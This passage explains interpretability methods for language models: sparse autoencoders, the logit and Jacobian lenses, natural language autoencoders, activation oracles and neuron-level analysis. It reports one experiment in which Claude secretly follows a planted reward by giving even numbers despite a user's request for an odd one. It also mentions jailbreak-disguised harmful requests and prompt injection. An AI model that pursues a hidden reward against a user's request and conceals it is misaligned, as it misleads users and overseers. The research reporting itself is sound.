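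Some features responded to the same concept in different languages, and in images as well as text. The researchers took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. On each version, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

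To test what a feature does, they set its strength to a chosen value while the model ran. The SAE rebuilt the activation with that value, and they added back whatever the original reconstruction had missed, so that only the chosen feature changed. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

A feature for addition in computer code shows how abstract a feature can be. It was active on the name of any function that added two numbers, whatever the name was. It was also active when a function did no adding itself but called another function that did, and inactive when the other function multiplied. The researchers then showed Claude a function that multiplied 1 by 2 and asked for the output. Normally Claude answered 2. When they set the addition feature to five times its highest value, Claude answered 3 and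 explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. A feature that only detected plus signs would not explain these results.

### What the dictionaries miss

Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million live features out of 34 million.

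Those 12 million features covered far from all the concepts the model could use. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To check whether a concept had a feature, Templeton and colleagues prompted the model with the concept's name, took the five most active features and had a person judge whether any of their labels referred specifically to that concept.

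Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often the concept appears in text. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. A dictionary with *N* live features had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in every *N* tokens, or slightly less often. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features, over 80 times as many. Training data would probably have to grow in proportion. Templeton and colleagues expect finding every feature in every layer with current methods to take much more computation than training Claude did.

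If someone searches a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a sonnet feature and finds none, that doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. The SAE may represent it by combining other features, just as "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The concept could also be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or in another layer of the model.

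The number of features for a concept also depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each more specific. This is called feature splitting. A small dictionary might similarly have one feature for poetry where a larger one had separate features for sonnets, limericks and nursery rhymes. Larger dictionaries also add features for new subjects, such as a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. No size is obviously correct, so we can't use an SAE to determine how many concepts of poetry a model has.

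Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that every sonnet produces one unit along a verse direction and one unit along a perpendicular sonnet direction. An SAE with a feature for each has a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 (again with λ at 1). But if the sonnet feature points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activation alone with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. Training therefore favours a verse feature that is active on most poems but inactive on sonnets. The passages that activate it most would all be verse, so they wouldn't reveal the gap. Absorption may be why the Arabic-script feature always missed the prefix for "the".

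Researchers have designed several improved dictionaries, which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, list by date. Most change how the encoder decides which features are active:

- Gated SAEs (May 2024) separate the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of its strength.
- TopK SAEs (June 2024) keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, and BatchTopK SAEs (July 2024) let that number vary from one activation to the next around a fixed average.
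- JumpReLU SAEs (July 2024) set a feature to zero below a learned threshold and leave it unchanged above it. In the worked example, verse would keep its full strength of 3.
- Matryoshka SAEs (December 2024) also require smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one to rebuild the activations by themselves, which encourages the SAE to keep its general features.

Smith and colleagues credit the Matryoshka design with substantial progress on absorption. Crosscoders, another variant, learn features that several layers share. But better designs haven't yet made a clear difference in practice. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs by training probes on each design's features, the newer ones did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant amount.

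### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAEs recover the concepts a model uses, their features should be good for detecting those concepts and for steering the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It took the concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for those models, so each concept was supposed to have a feature. The simpler methods learned each concept from 144 example texts, half of which contained it.

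The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score combines these ratings so that a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
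|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the example texts, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That score is respectable, but getting it required examples, which SAEs otherwise don't need, and simply counting words did almost as well. Choosing features this way didn't help with steering, where prompting did far better than every method that changed the activations.

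Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAEs are much better at steering when their features are labeled more accurately. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which each feature was active, then matched features to the tags they predicted best. Steering with the best matches scored about as high on several forums as Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but still below prompting.

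This is only a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen kept a small number of well-matched features, so their scores reflect good features rather than typical ones. They also compared their results with a published LoRA score that was measured on different concepts. Prompting did better on their simpler topics than on the original ones, and LoRA might have too. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in products than in research.

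Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAEs might help with detection. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and compared probes trained on up to 128 SAE features with five kinds of ordinary probe that read the activations directly. The SAE probes did best on 2.2% of the tasks. The researchers also tested the probes with as few as two training examples, with one class made rare, and with up to half of the training examples mislabelled. On average, SAE features did not meaningfully improve the results in any of these conditions.

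A probe built on an SAE can fail when the text changes language. One feature in that study identified the phrase "living room" in English text with a detection score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. So we can't assume that other features work in many languages as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does, although the two features come from different models and dictionaries.

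Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a weak comparison can make an SAE look better than it is. When the SAE probes could use every token in a text and the ordinary probes only the last one, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

Smith and colleagues found much the same with harmful requests. They trained classifiers on requests disguised with some jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, and tested them on requests disguised with other jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

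Smith and colleagues' most informative result came from a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions. On new kinds of request, it did significantly worse than a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded information about harmful intent. They also suggest that the SAE's features may have performed poorly because the model has no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe on the original activations succeeds by combining many other concepts. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

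### When labels and steering go wrong

Ronge and colleagues repeated parts of the Claude 3 Sonnet study on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer, and got the same basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

Other features didn't match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another, labelled as references to drinks such as wine and coffee, responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" alone.

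Layer 18 had five coffee features with slightly different labels, such as "coffee culture" and "cultural significance". For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted it particularly well. If the labels marked real differences, each feature should have responded more strongly to its own list than the other four features did. This happened for only two of the five lists. Feature splitting could explain why there are five features, but the labels don't show how the features differ, so a person choosing one to steer with would mostly be guessing.

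The effect of steering also depended on its strength. At a setting of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model didn't choose tennis until the setting reached 2. With a feature for coffee's effects on health, the model chose coffee at 5 and tea at 6, and its grammar was getting worse by 8. Ronge and colleagues picked these cases as warnings and didn't measure how common they are. A larger dictionary with better labels might have fewer of them. But anyone relying on a feature for safety would need to test that feature thoroughly, because its label doesn't reveal such problems.

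### Searching without knowing what to look for

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. A benchmark requires a named concept and labelled examples, and a probe is the natural tool when those are available. An SAE may be more useful for discovering concepts that nobody knew to look for. Training one takes a lot of compute, but researchers only have to do it once and can then check any new text against millions of features.

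In one example, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, although it can't forget a word that is still in the conversation. One of the features active just before its reply was for inner conflict and dilemmas. When the researchers set this feature to twice its highest natural value, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget it. They say they might not have thought to look for inner conflict in advance.

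Templeton and colleagues also made difference-of-means directions from the same handful of examples that had led them to several features. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and steering with them failed in most cases. With 144 examples per concept, Wu and colleagues found that difference-of-means directions did better than SAEs. SAEs may therefore have an advantage when examples are very scarce, but Templeton and colleagues looked at only a few cases, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage in detection.

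SAEs have helped find unsuspected faults in data. Smith and colleagues noticed through SAE features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before making their comparison, and acknowledge that the ordinary probes might otherwise have relied on it. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical sentences that often didn't match the labels in a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label in 25% of cases.

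Yet Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary logistic regression exposed many of the same labelling errors. It also revealed a flaw in a collection of human and AI writing, where the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. The SAE's advantage was partly convenience, because its features already had labels that people could look up. An SAE can also separate several independent patterns, whereas a probe finds one overall direction. Both checks started from data already sorted into two classes, so they don't show how well simpler methods would do without classes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that a future form of SAE might be useful even if current ones aren't.

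Incomplete coverage also limits discovery. An SAE is most likely to find concepts that are common in its training text, and a concept that nobody has named may well be rare. Even if the SAE has a feature for it, the labeling model has to describe it in existing words. That model could easily label an Othello feature for "a piece belonging to the player about to move" as "black pieces" if black was about to move in most of the sample positions.

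## Can a model's internal state be translated into words?

A language model already turns its final vector into scores for possible next tokens, by multiplying it by a fixed output matrix. Researchers can apply the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and see which tokens score highest. This method, the logit lens, needs no contrast set and no features to label:

scores = *W* · norm(*h*)

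Here *h* is the activation, *W* is the output matrix and norm is a rescaling step that the model applies before *W*. The logit lens works fairly well in late layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones, because it relies on every layer using the same directions for the same things, and those directions change between layers.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They took a thousand texts of 128 tokens each and calculated how a very small change to the activation *h* at position *t* would change the final-layer vector *z* at the same position and at every later one. The answer is a table of rates, called a Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors. Averaging these tables gives one matrix per layer:

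*J* = average over texts and positions of ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), where *t*′ ≥ *t*

scores = *W* · norm(*J* · *h*)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the word lists noisier.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the output matrix scores "rain" by the first and "tax" by the second, and an activation from a middle layer is (0, 2). Leaving out the rescaling, the logit lens gives 0 for "rain" and 2 for "tax". But suppose the two entries have swapped roles in this layer, so that raising the second by 0.01 raises the first entry of the final vectors by 0.01 on average, and vice versa. Multiplying by *J* then turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), and the J-lens gives "rain".

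Averaging over many texts helps separate what an activation represents from what the model does with it in a particular prompt. In a question about legs, strengthening the "spider" representation makes the answer "eight" more likely. Hardly any of the thousand texts contain such a question, so that effect mostly disappears from the average, while the model's tendency to say "spider" at some point remains. Averaging over ten texts was enough to outperform the older lenses.

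Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt for which they knew the intermediate concepts the model had to work out before answering. The J-lens found these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six, though its advantage was modest on two. They say the logit lens captures much of the same structure. The tuned lens, an older method that learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, came last. On one prompt, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" but gave fragments such as "valea" in earlier layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model, without showing the steps that led to it.

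Some words on these lists appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the list contained "ERROR" when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out. When Claude read a protein's raw sequence of letters, the list contained the protein's biological function. The logit lens gave mostly noise on the protein, and the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence. The protein example is encouraging for detecting dangerous know-how, because a text may contain it without ever naming its subject.

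The words can also play a part in the model's reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears on the list in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to 6. The same kind of swap produced the expected new answer on 70% of 50 similar questions.

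*J-Space* (2026), an outside explainer, reproduces the spider readout on a much smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was at the top of the J-lens list from layer 22 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

### What a list of words leaves out

Each J-lens direction corresponds to a single token. A prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, therefore appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the person reading the list of tokens has to put them together. With "biological" and "weapons", that person would also have to work out whether the words belong together, since a text about a biology laboratory next to an arms factory might produce both. Near-synonyms, word fragments and words with several meanings make the lists even harder to interpret.

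In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether an averaged matrix is too crude to read them. Even in the middle layers, they can't make sense of some lists.

They also measured how much of a concept the J-lens directions account for. To get a vector for each concept, they took the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Then they found the sum of 16 J-lens directions that came closest to this concept vector. This sum, which they call the J-space component, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

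The J-space component is small, but it had most of the effect on what Claude reported. In one experiment, Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the J-space components of two items put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, the parts outside the J-space, at the same strength did so in 5%. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

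The other 93% of the variance may still matter. Variance scales with the square of length, so a component with 6.25% of the variance is a quarter as long as the whole vector. *J-Space* points out that a share of variance is not a share of the model's dimensions or of its information. The remainder may also contain concepts that the J-lens misses because they have no single-token name.

Another experiment shows the model using information outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the J-lens directions. Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" was on the word list in both tasks, but only the answer about authors depended on it.

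A model can also use information when the matching word is missing from the list. When Claude continued a text with lines of similar length, it broke its own lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared on the list. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked about the line length. A list without "anthrax" is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using what it knows about anthrax.

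Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace", which in one theory of consciousness makes selected information available to the whole brain. *J-Space* objects that a transformer has no clearly separate specialist systems and no feedback loops within a single run. It also notes that a link between the J-space and verbal reports isn't surprising, because the method looks for directions that make the model say words. For the same reason, the J-lens can't show whether a model also has thoughts that don't correspond to words. The spider and author experiments are better evidence, since the altered word differed from the answer. But swapping concepts across a range of questions, such as France for China in questions about a capital or continent, gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was made at double strength.

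### Describing an activation in prose

A paragraph can express how several concepts are related, which a list of words can't. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models, called natural language autoencoders (NLAs), to describe activations in paragraphs. One model writes the description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also compresses and rebuilds activations, but an NLA's compressed form is ordinary text.

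The describing model has never been given an activation in place of a word, so at first it produces nonsense. To get it started, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and summarize what a language model's internal state might contain at the end of each. They trained the describing model to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the rebuilding model to do the reverse.

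In the main training that follows, the describing model writes several descriptions of an activation, and the rebuilding model turns each into a vector. The describing model gets a larger reward the closer the vector is to the original activation, so it becomes more likely to write descriptions that lead to close matches. Meanwhile, the rebuilding model learns to produce closer vectors. A penalty discourages the describing model from drifting too far from its initial style.

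The reconstruction score is the share of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the NLA gives 3, the score is 0.7. The initial summaries scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the description to be true. The two models could converge on "a poem about the sea" as their description of tax forms, and the score would still be excellent. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. A library's shelf number similarly identifies a book without describing its contents.

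In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found private codes like this in small models trained on artificial texts. In all five standard runs, the rebuilding model came to rely on false claims. When Dingeto substituted a rebuilding model that had been trained separately, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, so the code worked mainly between the two models that had trained together.

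Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. In some early runs without the initial summaries, however, the descriptions became garbled while the scores rose. The researchers think that enough further training would probably produce hidden codes in any NLA.

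### Right in theme, wrong in detail

Even without a code, the descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the subject. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records included a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention.

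Dingeto's audit of a published NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B suggests why. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true figure is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. But paraphrasing a description hardly affected the score, while hiding its content words lowered it sharply, so the score depended mostly on the general subject. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about three times less accurately than the general subject, so many of the details described may not have been in the activations.

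More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior. The studies used different models and measures, which may explain the difference. Chen limited the increase by rewarding each description for how well it captures the range of activations it could fit, instead of one best guess.

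Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, directly rewarded the describing model for true claims and penalized it for false ones, using a language model to compare the claims with the text. Adding this reward for a short period at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges.

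People who use NLAs can check the descriptions in several ways:

- They can compare claims about the text with the text itself.
- They can give more weight to themes than to details, and to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens, which are more often true.
- They can delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Deleting true claims does more harm on average, but the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases.
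- They can look for the same concept with an SAE or a probe, or edit the description and steer the model with the result.

The claims of interest are usually about what the model is thinking, and steering can confirm these where comparison with the text can't. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the model's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the NLA descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. But the behavior was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce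 it through Anthropic's public interface. They also used similar edits on a planned rhyme, and used descriptions alone to investigate why a model answered English prompts in other languages.

NLAs can reveal information that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to work out an author's age group or native language, or the period a book was written in. It was almost always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so someone with a strong model and the full text may gain little from an NLA on questions like these.

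Their results also show that a higher reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful description. After the first 100 rounds of training, the score kept rising, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for revealing how Qwen had solved a maths problem. Details about the period and the solution method apparently helped less in rebuilding the activation than whatever replaced them.

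### Asking a question about an activation

An NLA may never mention the concept a researcher cares about. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?", so a researcher can ask about the concept directly. Its training examples need known answers, which researchers usually get from the text that produced the activation. For example, if a user asks for a paradox about quantum mechanics, the activations that follow should contain information about that request.

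Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their describing models into oracles by training them further on such questions. These oracles did better than ones made directly from Claude. But a simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce the words just before the activation, often worked about as well and cost less.

Rewording a question could change an oracle's score by 10 points in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. In a test involving a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle explained the assistant's answer with an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. The researchers found such inventions harder to spot than an NLA's, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question. If someone asks an oracle whether an activation relates to biological weapons, the question may contribute to a "yes". An NLA mentioning the subject unprompted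 is better evidence, though if it doesn't mention the subject, that is weaker evidence of absence than an oracle's "no".

### Is the model representing biological weapons here?

Suppose that a model is partway through a passage in which a character prepares an attack with anthrax. A J-lens, an NLA and a probe might give these invented answers:

| | J-lens | NLA | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | "weapon", "spores", "terror", "fiction" | A paragraph about a thriller in which a scientist plans an attack with smallpox | 0.93 |
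| Needed beforehand | Unlabeled texts | Two specially trained copies of the model | Labeled examples |
| Work for each activation | One matrix multiplication per layer, then the output scores | Writing about 500 tokens | One dot product |

The word list gives a quick idea of the subject and could reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for, but it doesn't show whether "fiction" applies to the attack or to something else. The paragraph connects the two, and it is probably right that the passage is a thriller, since NLAs are most reliable about themes. The smallpox is the kind of detail they get wrong, and such details may separate a policy report from a usable protocol. An NLA is also too slow for routine use on long texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token beyond about ten thousand.

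The probe's score of 0.93 is the least informative of the three answers. If its training examples contrasted weapons with gardening, it may give the same score to a thriller, a treaty and a recipe that all involve weapons. But the probe is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can count its mistakes on labeled texts and choose a threshold accordingly. A J-lens direction can serve as a probe for a single word such as "anthrax" without being trained on labeled examples, though researchers would still need labeled texts to measure how often it was wrong.

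That difference matters most when a method finds no sign of a concept. "Weapon" may be missing from a word list because the concept has no convenient token or because the model is using it in some other form, and a written description of the model's state may leave it out. A low probe score can also be wrong, but researchers can measure how often if their test texts include laboratory writing that never mentions a weapon.

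## Does a concept sit in one place or is it spread through the model?

A probe finds a concept as one direction in one layer, but a good score doesn't show that the model keeps the concept there and nowhere else. Abdelwahab and colleagues, for example, could detect ambition in all the later layers they tested. A model could represent verse in several kinds of place:

| Possible location | What it would mean for verse | Evidence that would favor it |
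|---|---|---|
| One neuron | A single unit responds to verse | It is inactive on other text, and the model stops writing verse without it |
| A direction | A weighted combination of many numbers measures verse | The combination separates verse from prose better than any neuron, and adding more of it makes the output more like verse |
| A shape in several dimensions | Kinds of verse lie along a curve or fill a region | Moving along the curve turns one form into the next, while a straight line between them gives nonsense |
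| A set of weights | Certain stored numbers hold what the model knows about verse | Changing them affects verse on every prompt and little else |
| A path across layers | One layer registers line breaks, a later one recognizes verse and another finds a rhyme | Blocking one step disrupts the steps after it |

More than one of these can be true at once, since a path has to run through neurons and directions.

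### The case against single neurons

A single neuron would be the most convenient place for a concept, because researchers could read it without training a probe or an SAE. But in early examples, single neurons responded to unrelated things. In one image model, pictures of cats' faces and car fronts activated the same neuron, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that respond to both "poetry" and "dice".

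Superposition would explain such mixtures. In the toy network that fitted five features into two dimensions, the features pointed in five directions around a circle. If each dimension were a neuron, a neuron lined up with one feature would also respond to two others, at 31% of full strength. With thousands of features, nearly every neuron would respond to many unrelated things.

A neuron can also respond to a mixture of features without superposition. The same essay gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular to each other but not lined up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents poetry as (0.71, 0.71) and dice as (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds equally to both, even though two features fit into two dimensions without interference. A polysemantic neuron is therefore a poor unit for reading these features, but it doesn't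 show that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of SAE features from their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet and measured how well each feature's activations correlated with those of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand. The neurons were much harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

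A correlation of 0.3 between a neuron and a feature could arise in two ways. If a neuron is either on or off and responds to eleven equally rare things, and a feature responds to only one of them, their correlation is about 1/√11, or 0.3. The eleven things could be unrelated, as superposition predicts. They could also be eleven kinds of car, in which case the neuron responds to one broad concept that the SAE has split into narrower ones. The second explanation is harder to reconcile with the sample of best-matching neurons that Templeton and colleagues inspected, because those neurons had almost nothing in common with the features.

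### What a neuron reads and writes

Part of the disagreement comes from treating neurons and directions as rivals. In many current models, a neuron computes its activation *a* from the residual stream *x* using two directions, *g* and *u*:

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The neuron then multiplies a third, fixed direction *w* by the activation *a* and adds the result to the stream. If *g* · *x* is 3 and *u* · *x* is −2, *a* is about −5.7 and the neuron adds −5.7*w*. If *g* · *x* is −4 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the neuron adds only 0.14*w*.

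A neuron can push the residual stream in two opposite directions, which researchers call its positive and negative poles. The two poles may respond to different text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. On this view, the question is whether the directions that individual neurons read and write correspond to concepts, or only combinations of those directions do.

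### The 2026 case for neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic examples of concepts spread across neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find one of these examples in 2019. A car feature in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and the discoverers concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, so nothing was being stored.

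The retrained image models are stronger evidence because they test a prediction. Superposition implies that a smaller network should mix more unrelated things. But when Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones instead had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reached the opposite conclusion for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, where the directions along which activations vary most gave fuller and clearer explanations than neurons did. Both results could be right, since AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1.

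For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and roughly 2–4% were not yet understood. The offshoots develop during training through what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

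That example shows how much the 90% depends on what counts as one job. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count two. The figure also depends on the cut-off for ignoring weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a stricter cut-off makes it look more specific to the Titanic. Considering only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, though from small samples.

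In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used a different standard. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and 5,203 of these captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations. An explanation such as "the Titanic" could fail that test and still describe a neuron's main function. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is therefore due partly to the change of standard and partly to newer models and better tools.

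Cammarata's colleagues tested neurons in ways that rely less on judging whether things are related. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many small blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction error (its loss) rose by 2.9%. Most of what these neurons contribute therefore comes from a few strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

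Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that dominated the rest, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method can reveal that a neuron plays the same role in texts that look unrelated, but they also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

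AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each, and another model used the descriptions to predict where the neurons would be active. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test, because a description as vague as "American places" would be enough to tell passages about Colorado from random ones. A 95% success rate also allows many false alarms. If a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, a predictor that wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise about 50 false alarms for every true case.

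The researchers also ran two harder tests. In the first, they removed a neuron and put in activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the recoverable damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active. In the second, texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were vague.

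inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, shows how much the 92.2% depends on what is counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai needed to keep 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

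The same test on 23 open models gave mixed results. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The strong activations are a small share of the total, but there are still far too many for anyone to read as an account of a single token.

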